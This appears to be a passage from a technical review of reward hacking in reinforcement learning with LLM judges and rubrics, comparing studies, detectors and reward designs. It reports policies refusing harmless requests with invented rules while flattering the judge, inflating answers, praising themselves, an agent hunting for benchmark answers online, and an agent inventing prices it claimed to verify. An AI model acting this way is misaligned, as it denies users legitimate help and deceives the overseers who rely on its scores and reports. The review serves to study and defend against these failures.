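Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured this effect on open-ended questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the model wrote 16 answers per question. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same.

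A panel of three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria, with 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. These figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts. To convert them to the error rates used so far, we need to know what share of criteria the answers really met. If that share was about 29%, as the panel's grades of the untrained model suggest, GPT-4o-mini credited roughly 15% of unmet criteria and missed 23% of met ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same calculation gives about 7% and 11%.

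Mahmoud and colleagues then compared checkpoints 25 updates apart on 300 test questions per subject. They looked only at criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the one before, and calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

If 40 equally weighted criteria are newly credited and the whole panel rejects 26 of them, the rate is 65%. The rate probably leaves out some wrong credits because it counts only unanimous rejections.

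| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Training against the weak judge improved the policy at first. The panel's reward for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 updates, then fell to 0.36 by update 450, while the weak judge's reward kept rising. Part of the rise in the exploitation rate may therefore come from real improvements running out.

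The panel can also be wrong. When judged against medical and science experts, its members had macro-F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3, while GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1. The panel is hardly better by this test, so some of the 15% to 21% may be disagreement between equally good graders. GPT-4o-mini scored only four to six points lower, which was enough to produce a very different training run, though each configuration ran only once.

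A language model sorted the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the reason for the mistake, and three reasons were about equally common. Suppose the kettle rubric requires the agent to tell the customer the amount of the refund and where it will go. A judge might wrongly give credit because the message states only the amount, only implies the destination, or is about refunds in general. The weak judge made about seven times as many such errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. With either judge, splitting a criterion that has two conditions into two criteria would probably prevent many of the errors in which only one condition is met.

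### What the rubric leaves out

A second problem, which better grading did not solve, was that the panel's preference reversed when its models judged without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the panel pairs of medical answers, one from the untrained model and one from the policy trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on about 86% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on roughly 80% when it didn't.

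| Average rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Untrained | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is what the rubrics reward. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors and unwanted content. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As answers met more of the criteria for what they should contain, they made more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false barely changed. The additional false claims therefore seem to come from the policy writing more.

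The judges without a rubric were not entirely neutral, because their instructions counted against the style the policy had learned. The judges were told to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. A reader who wants every relevant fact might prefer the trained policy more often than these judges did.

A stronger judge corrects wrong verdicts but cannot add missing criteria. In both subjects, training with the strong judge at least halved the loss in overall quality but did not eliminate it.

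One proposed remedy is to update the rubric during training, because a fixed rubric cannot cover every habit the policy will develop. Rezaei and colleagues, in work that Mahmoud and colleagues cite, derive new criteria by comparing pairs of answers as training proceeds. The Scale AI study did not test this but lists it as a next step, along with changing the weights and adding criteria for specific faults.

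Some omissions do less harm. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, incomplete rubrics lowered performance only gradually, while reversed criteria lowered a score from 23.4 to 2.9. They also report that policies scored higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, when the training rubrics were written using reference answers (35.9, against 32.0 without them).

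### Do the gains show up under other graders?

Rubric training can improve a policy's scores on rubrics it never trained on. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The untrained model scored 0.214. Training with the strong judge raised the score to 0.316. Training with the weak judge raised it to a peak of 0.293 after 200 updates, but it fell to 0.277 by update 450, losing about a fifth of the gain.

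This is good evidence that the policy learned more than the training judge's quirks. But HealthBench also scores answers mostly on what they contain, so it rewards some of the same habits. When the panel compared HealthBench answers without a rubric, it still preferred the untrained model on 57% of the questions with a clear winner. However, the average overall rating fell by only 0.24, compared with 1.02 on the original questions.

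*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains from training Qwen3-4B with a judge that had no added bias. Training on HealthBench raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training on VerInstruct raised its score on IFBench, a test of following verifiable instructions, from 31.7 to 33.3. Both trained models scored slightly lower than the untrained model on a general writing test. The gains are modest, and clearest on tasks similar to the training data.

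### Judges that reason can be deceived too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge is harder to exploit when it reasons before giving its verdict. The study used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge. It trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate the reference judge's scores from 0 to 9, then trained policies against these smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge graded the policies on 1,000 separate prompts. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, times 100.

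| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference score as training continues |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning, learned from the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rises to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, learned from the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rises to a high level |
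| 8B, reasoning, learned from scores only | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |

Agreement on the fixed test set poorly predicts these outcomes. The 14B judge with rubrics has the highest agreement in the table, yet policies learned to exploit it. Using larger judges without reasoning only delayed the decline, and penalizing drift from the starting policy did not prevent it.

The high final scores in these rows came from answers that exploited the judge. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse harmless requests, justify the refusal with an invented rule, and add text assuring the judge that the refusal was correct. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers and found this strategy in all of them. The reference judge gave such answers high scores, and several changes to its instructions did not stop this.

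The strategy also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from an established model, the policy won 89.6% of the time, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. It scored 39.1% on the hard prompts. Another policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, used similar tricks and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

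The training judges had learned from the reference judge's reasoning, so they may have picked up its weaknesses, and a policy that learned to exploit those weaknesses in training could also exploit them in the reference judge. This can't be the whole explanation, because the policy also fooled GPT-4.1. So a second LLM judge may not be an independent check on the first. In this case, reading a few dozen answers would have been more informative than either judge's score.

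### Some weaknesses take hundreds of steps to find

With a real judge, it is hard to tell which weakness a policy is exploiting or when it started doing so. Wang and colleagues therefore added known biases to a judge. In each training run, the reward was the ordinary judge's score plus 0.5 if a second judge detected one chosen feature. The feature was either certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular format.

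The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers, and a value below 1 means it was less common in the successful ones. The last column gives the score after training on IFBench or HealthBench. Without an added bias, the score was 33.3 for IFBench and 47.4 for HealthBench.

| Training data and rewarded feature | Exploited from step | Odds ratio | Score after training |
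|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct, blessings | Never | | |
| HealthBench, blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench, format | Never | | |

On each dataset, the policy found a bias in the judge sooner if good answers already tended to contain the feature the judge favored, probably because rewarding those answers also reinforced the feature. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two unexploited features were too rare for the policy to discover before training ended. With more training, the policy might have exploited them too.

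Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage, leaving both policies worse than they were before training. It appeared only after about 460 steps, so a 400-step trial run would have missed it.

Whether a run collapses also depends partly on chance, so one successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs that were trained on mathematics against the same kind of judge and differed only in their random seed. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, and the behaviour was entrenched within about 170 steps. In the collapsed run that Zhao and colleagues reported, 94% of the outputs were short opening phrases.

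### Stronger judges and earlier warnings

The most obvious remedy is a better judge. In one comparison Gupta and Joshi report, training against judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse, while training against judges at 92% or above improved it. But accuracy is only a rough guide to how well a judge will train a policy. They also describe a judge with a checklist that trained better policies than specialized reward models did, even though it was less accurate on a standard test.

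Better judges also need more compute. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge, for about 120 hours.

A developer can also train the judge on the inputs that fool it. In the experiments with empty answers, this reduced the average number of wrong acceptances per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. A new search still found inputs that made the improved judges accept 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers, so the developer has to repeat the training as new weaknesses appear.

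If the judge can't be fixed, the developer can stop training before the policy gets worse. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for this that needs no second judge, the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its prompt. A program then calculates the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these answers without the rubric and with it, and subtracts:

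Δ = ℓ(without rubric) − ℓ(with rubric).

Δ is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the policy's answers without the rubric become more like those it would give with the rubric. In each of the four main runs, Δ correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. But the training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop training earlier.

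Stopping at the peak of Δ had a small benefit in these runs. Across three policy sizes trained with the weak judge, it lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, while following the training judge lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The benefit could be larger if a policy collapses, but none did in this study. Δ also can't detect what a rubric omits, because it compares the policy with its own attempts to follow that rubric. With the strong judge, Δ kept improving until near the end of training, although the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

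Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, propose checking what a high score depends on. A program makes five versions of an answer with a different format and the same content, and five with different content and the same format. It then calculates

G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content),

where each Δ is the average drop in the judge's score. The answer is suspicious if G is above about 0.6. In one example, a good summary lost 0.08 when the format changed and 0.15 when the content changed, so G was 0.35 and the summary passed.

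The full detector also checks the reasoning and compares the judge's scores with human scores. On 1,200 cases labeled by people, 71.7% of its alarms were correct, and it found 75.2% of the exploits. In runs with ten checkpoints, it typically warned of a decline three checkpoints before people noticed one. When the developers responded by penalizing suspicious formatting, switching judges or filtering data, the policy's win rate with human raters rose from 52.1% to 60.4%. This is some of the most direct evidence for a remedy, because people judged the result.

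The format test alone found only 11% to 18% of exploits that don't depend on format, such as confident false statements or invented citations. With the other two checks added, the detector found 71% to 75%. Most of that improvement came from the comparison with human scores, so a developer who leaves out the human labels would miss many more of these exploits.

A language model can also look for exploitation in the training logs. Wang and colleagues gave an agent the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics from their six exploited runs, without telling it about the added biases. By comparing early answers with late ones, the agent detected the exploitation in all six. Its estimates of when exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of one run. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. All six runs contained an exploit, so this comparison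 does not measure false alarms.

### What carries over to agents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments on single answers. Studies that train agents are lacking for LLM judges, as they are for outcome checks, so predictions about agents have to combine the single-answer results with what is known about judges on long trajectories.

Judges are often less reliable than this at the start of training. Im's main judge, for example, accepted failed customer-service episodes almost as often as successful ones. A policy trained on its verdicts would get only about 6% of the signal that the final-state check provides, even before it learned to exploit the judge. Success is also rarer on long tasks, so a wrongly accepted attempt is more likely to be the only one in its group that earns a reward.

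However, an agent's record, unlike a single answer, contains evidence that the policy did not write. For example, the database's reply shows that the refund went to a gift card, even if the agent claims otherwise. A judge that reads these replies in full should be harder to deceive than the judges in the experiments above. This protection disappears if the developer shortens the tool replies, and it is weaker where the agent writes the files or notes that the judge relies on.

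The monitoring methods could also work for agents, but they would take much more compute. Coding trajectories in RuVerBench average 49,400 tokens. At that length, a panel of three judges would read about 44 million tokens to grade 300 attempts at one checkpoint, even if each judge checked the whole rubric in one call. Separate calls for each criterion, which are more accurate on such trajectories, would use even more tokens. Measuring the self-internalization gap requires no judge, but with ten attempts at each of 300 tasks, the agent would have to complete 3,000 extra trajectories per checkpoint.

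## Which reward suits which task, and how can rewards be combined?

A program can check parts of an agent's work on a research report, but it can't compare the report with one correct final state. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains report-writing agents mainly on a judge's rubric score and adds smaller rewards for format, citation quality and sufficient searching. The right weight for each kind of reward depends on what a program can verify, what a verdict costs and which mistakes the developer can tolerate.

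### Four kinds of task

In the table, "judgment" marks an entry that seems to follow from the evidence but has no direct experiment behind it.

| Task | Outcome check | Shaped reward | LLM judge | Main error to expect | Cost of a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable end state, such as a short answer | Main reward (worked for DeepSeek-R1-Zero) | Helps if successes are rare (TRACE beat GRPO by 5.6 points on one test) | Backup for answers in unusual formats (judgment) | Right answers rejected: 7% to 14% in mathematics (Huang and colleagues) | Almost nothing (judgment) |
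| Tests that cover part of the goal, such as a software repair | Main reward, once known wrong patches fail (Rajan) | Risky, because special cases can earn partial passes (judgment) | Second look at patches that pass (judgment) | Wrong patches accepted: 0.9% to 43.5% on DeepSWE (Rajan; TestJack) | Cheap to run, but repairing SWE-bench Pro took 404 engineer-hours |
| Open-ended report | Format only (judgment) | Small terms for citations and searching (*DEEPRUBRIC*) | Main reward, one requirement at a time (94.7% balanced accuracy for the best judge of Peng and colleagues) | Longer answers that meet the rubric but are worse overall (Mahmoud and colleagues) | One or more judge calls, up to about $66 for a PaperBench submission |
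| Rule-bound service with irreversible actions | Necessary, but misses skipped lookups in 8% to 17% of successes (Rabinovich and colleagues) | Deduction for each forbidden call (judgment) | Explanations and tone only (judgment) | Forbidden changes approved: 6 of 11 by GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy (Im) | Cheap for rule code, but a judge has to read the whole conversation |

The last row needs the most care, because when rewards are summed, a courteous message can partly offset an unauthorized cancellation. A judge alone is also a poor safeguard. GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change only when it had the policy, and then it also rejected most of the correct conversations. Where the rules are clear enough to program, blocking a forbidden call before it runs is safer than penalizing it afterward, because a penalty only makes the call less likely. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents for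 safety with rubrics covering the whole trajectory, describes this use of rubric rewards as underexplored.

Long records are expensive to judge. According to *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026), grading them with frontier models often dominates the cost of training. The paper found small judges with task-specific rubrics more useful than larger ones, including GPT-4o. However, in the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy learned to exploit the weaker judge, so a cheap judge needs testing over a full training run. *Agent-R²* (2026), which trains agents to produce work files, does not use a judge with tools because the extra calls made training inefficient. Its judge instead reads the finished files alongside a rubric and reference files.

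### When a weighted sum rewards failure

The simplest combination is a weighted sum. Suppose an agent earns 1 for success plus 1.5 times its progress, which ranges from 0 to 1. A failed attempt with progress 0.8 scores 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.20. A successful attempt with progress 0.1, perhaps because it took a route the designer didn't foresee, scores 1 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 1.15, so training favors the failed attempt.

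With weight w on progress, a success with progress p₁ outscores a failure with progress p₀ if

1 + w · p₁ > w · p₀, which means w · (p₀ − p₁) < 1.

The difference in progress can't exceed 1, so any progress weight below 1 puts every success above every failure. In the example the difference is 0.7, so the weight can be anything below 1/0.7, or about 1.43. In designs that give weight w to the outcome and 1 − w to progress, every success outranks every failure only if w is above 0.5.

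This bound applies to single attempts, but training compares policies by their average reward, and a weight below the bound can still favor the worse policy. At a weight of 0.5, a policy with 60% success and average progress of 0.9 earns 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05, while one with 70% success and average progress of 0.5 earns 0.95. The second policy earns more only if the weight is below the difference in success divided by the difference in progress, here 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. No positive weight correctly ranks every possible pair of policies by success rate.

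The bound also doesn't help when every attempt in a group fails. In that case, GRPO divides by a small standard deviation, which magnifies the effect of even a tiny weight on progress or a tiny penalty per turn.

### Making the other terms depend on success

A gate prevents a failed attempt from earning the other rewards. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) uses one for questions that require specialist knowledge:

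total reward = format reward + answer reward + (p if the answer is correct, otherwise 0),

where p is the share of reasoning criteria that the response meets. In the kettle example, the gift-card run would earn nothing for its confident message, even if the message deceived the judge. The guessed refund would still earn less than the refund that followed the rules.

A gate gives no credit for partial progress, so it helps little when almost every attempt fails. A false negative also does more harm with a gate, because a correct attempt that the check rejects loses its judge reward as well. Even with a gate, a policy can gain reward by improving its reasoning score while getting fewer answers right, unless the reasoning term is small.

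If a judge's only job is to rank successful attempts, its term in the reward can be very small. For example, a success could earn 1 + 0.05j, where j is the judge's score from 0 to 1, and a failure 0. A policy that succeeds 64% of the time then always earns more on average than one that succeeds 60% of the time, because the second can average at most 0.60 × 1.05 = 0.63. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) uses a related design, in which an automatic check divides the attempts into right and wrong, and a reward model's scores can change the order only within each group.

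In groups with both right and wrong answers, that reward model separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.79 and a median of 0.92. Its ranking was poor in some groups, which is a good reason to limit its influence. However, these figures don't measure how well it ranks right answers against each other, which the design also relies on.

The final check can also define the credit for each step, for example when continuations are used to estimate how a turn changes the chance of success. An attempt's credits then add up to its final result minus its initial chance of success, so extra steps can't raise the total. TRACE links turn credits to the final result more loosely, by adding them to an advantage based on the final answer.

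### Small differences between scores, large advantages

Suppose a judge gives four failed attempts scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.54, and the extra 0.04 is noise. The mean is 0.51 and the standard deviation is √[(3 × 0.01² + 0.03²)/4] = 0.0173. GRPO gives the last attempt an advantage of 0.03/0.0173 = +1.73, the same advantage a real success gets in a group of eight attempts with two successes.

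Pass-or-fail rewards limit this effect. In a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.33 with one success and 0.50 with four. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that dividing by it therefore changes the relative weight of mixed groups, those with both successes and failures, by a factor of at most 1.51. For mixed groups of up to 16, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) gives a minimum standard deviation of 0.24. Continuous scores have no such minimum.

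In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, a model recommends items and its reward is the share of 40 people who named them. If only one list in a group contains an item that one person named, that list can get the same advantage as if all 40 had named it. One training run with these fractional rewards diverged after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally after the researchers added a control on length, so this is a worst case.

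*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a minimum error for the update in agent training. For a given amount of noise in the reward, this minimum is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. The variance is 0.0003 in the four-attempt example and 0.1875 when two of eight attempts succeed, so the minimum error per attempt would be 625 times as high in the four-attempt example.

Experiments suggest that the harm depends on the kind of reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that omitting the division improved results with dense, noisy rewards but made little difference in mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained forecasting agents with and without the division. Agents trained with it gave probabilities that were too extreme, but they picked the right outcome about as often as agents trained without it. In the simulated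 control tasks of *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, the division made little difference except in one short-horizon task.

Omitting the division makes the noise smaller, but an advantage can still have the wrong sign. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyzes this case for judges whose scores change with how a response is presented. If an attempt is 0.01 better than the average of its group of eight, and the judge's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.02, the attempt gets a negative advantage about 30% of the time. Averaging four independent verdicts per attempt would reduce this to 14%, but would require four times as many verdicts.

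### Long-MDR keeps the scale of the reward

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to research questions about images, with up to 75 turns of tool use per attempt. A judge compares the final answer with the correct one and returns a score a from 0 to 1, so a partly correct list can earn partial credit. The reward is

r = max(0, a + Δ), or 0 if any turn contains more than one tool call.

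The adjustment Δ changes by 0.10 for each of these behaviors:

- It falls if an unsuccessful agent stops after fewer than three tool calls.
- It falls if an unsuccessful agent uses up a turn's length limit without acting.
- It falls if an unsuccessful agent keeps repeating stock phrases.
- It falls if the agent repeats a search, even when its answer is right.
- It rises if a fully correct agent never needed an instruction from the environment to use a tool.

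A fully correct attempt that keeps to one tool call per turn earns at least 0.9, so these adjustments can't push it far below a partly correct one. Because the minimum reward is 0, the penalties have no effect on a completely wrong answer. If every attempt at a question is completely wrong, they all earn 0, even if some incurred fewer penalties than others. The limit on tool calls is much stricter, since a single turn with two calls cancels the reward for a correct answer.

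Tai and colleagues then use RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They chose it because the judge's scores vary slightly when it grades the same answer again. With RLOO, the score of 0.54 in the earlier example gets an advantage of +0.04. A success in a group of eight with two successes gets +0.86, more than 20 times as much.

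The agent ranked first on five of six benchmarks among agents with 7 to 9 billion parameters, by margins of 0.4 to 3.4 points, and second on the sixth. The study didn't repeat the training with the division for comparison, and it also used a stronger teacher model early on and raised the turn limit in stages. The results therefore show that the reward can work in a long-horizon run, but not how much it contributed.

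An answer-based reward also treats a copied answer the same as one the agent found through its own research. In one training attempt, the agent had to count the life rings beside a hotel pool. At its 30th tool call, a search for the image's web address led to a page about a benchmark. The agent then visited GitHub and Hugging Face looking for the question and its answer. It later found the hotel by an ordinary image search and answered correctly. During formal evaluation, the researchers blocked access to benchmark repositories and public answer pages.

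### A separate verifier for intermediate steps

Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, score steps with fixed programs. Each program extracts something checkable from the trajectory, such as an arithmetic equation, a quoted source or a version of some code. It then tests that item against recorded evidence and gives the resulting credit to the turn that produced it. The reward for turn t is

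rₜ = w · E (on the last turn only) + (1 − w) · pₜ,

where E is the outcome reward and pₜ the verified credit for that turn. An attempt's process credits add up to at most 1. Training uses only the outcome for the first 50 updates. After that, each group of attempts gets its own w, drawn at random between 0 and 1.

The ablations used Qwen3.5-4B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents.

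| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 46.78% |
| Match with annotated evidence, without the outcome | 47.27% |
| Outcome only | 57.73% |
| Outcome plus a judge's step scores | 58.28% |
| Outcome plus the separate verifier | 60.18% |
| Outcome plus match with annotated evidence | 61.40% |

Step rewards alone taught the agent almost nothing about answering correctly, even when they were based on annotated evidence. Adding these evidence-based rewards to the outcome reward improved results by 3.67 points. The verifier's step rewards produced about two thirds of that gain without using the annotations. The judge's produced only 15% of it, but the judge was a small model (Qwen3.5-9B), and a stronger one might do better. On visual mathematics, the judge's scores led to slightly better results than the verifier's (35.20% against 34.54%). Xu and colleagues suggest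 that their visual checks don't assess the meaning of the reasoning.

About half the random weights fall below 0.5. At those weights, a failed attempt with well-supported steps can score higher than a successful one. Accuracy rose anyway, perhaps because successful attempts usually also contained better evidence. A policy could also write easy equations that pass the programs' checks but don't help solve the problem.

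The advantage over outcome-only training also appeared with PPO (57.60% against 55.10%) and with a 9B model (66.67% against 63.20%). HotpotQA has 7,405 test questions, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain these gaps. But the listed training settings use one random seed, and attempts had at most three to five steps. The results are therefore weak evidence about a 75-turn search, where much more can go wrong between one verified item and the next.

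### A recipe that mixes checks and judges

*AgentOmnia* (2026) trains agents on consumer services, business systems and office work. Each task's metadata determines whether a program, a judge with a rubric, or both grade an attempt. If the program fails to run, a judge grades the attempt instead. The final rewards are all 0 or 1, which limits how much GRPO can magnify small differences, although a noisy judge can still flip an attempt's reward. A policy could also exploit the fallback by learning to make the program fail when the judge would give a higher reward.

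Before training, the recipe tests candidate judges on groups of attempts with known correct grades. Ordinary accuracy can hide cases where a judge gives an advantage the wrong sign, an error that matters in GRPO. Suppose only the first of four attempts is right, and the judge scores them 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2. The average is 0.55, so two of the three failures get a positive advantage. The recipe measures this error separately for right and wrong attempts. It also tests whether the judge preserves the ranking and size of the advantages, gives the same scores when run again, and handles difficult criteria as well as easy ones. A judge must reach a minimum on every measure, so a high average can't make up for one serious weakness.

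During training, a language model examines suspicious attempts that earned high rewards. In one, the agent invented prices for groceries that weren't listed and claimed to have verified the total. In another, the agent found the best set of suppliers but had no proof that it was the best.

The same analysis suggests new reward terms, such as the recipe's proposed reward for valid tool calls. Invalid calls made up as many as 10% of calls on some tasks, and over 70% of them occurred in failed attempts. But this shows that invalid calls were more common in failures than in successes only if failed attempts accounted for a smaller share of all calls.

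### How to validate a reward

The evidence supports four steps, the last of which has to continue throughout training.

1. Label a sample by hand. Two people should grade attempts by the agent that will be trained, without seeing the automatic verdicts. They first need to agree on what counts as success, which Im's two annotators found hard for policy compliance. The sample also needs enough failures. If a check accepts none of 300 failed attempts, its false-positive rate is probably below about 1%, which can still be too high if the agent rarely succeeds.

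2. Measure errors in both directions. Im's main judge looked excellent on successful episodes but passed nearly all the failed ones too. Separate error rates reveal this and make it possible to correct a measured pass rate. For training, the sign errors that *AgentOmnia* measures are more informative, because GRPO learns from comparisons within a group.

3. Evaluate the trained policy with a judge that had no part in training, and also without the training rubric. The reference panel of Mahmoud and colleagues reversed its preference when it judged without the rubric. It isn't enough for the judge to be a different model from the policy. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B with GPT-5-mini as the judge, which reduces the risk of a shared bias, but the policy can still learn GPT-5-mini's weaknesses. The researchers therefore also compared answers from before and after training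 by hand and found no systematic decline. People should read some answers in any case, because a policy can also deceive a judge that had no part in its training, as the one that refused harmless requests did.

4. Repeat the audit as the policy changes. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, exploitation of the weak judge grew during training, and in another experiment self-praise took hold so late that a single early audit would have missed it. Each audit should include the attempts with the highest rewards and identify the cause of every wrong one. *AgentOmnia* distinguishes reward hacking from judge failures, faulty environments and rubrics that are too permissive, since each of these needs a different repair.
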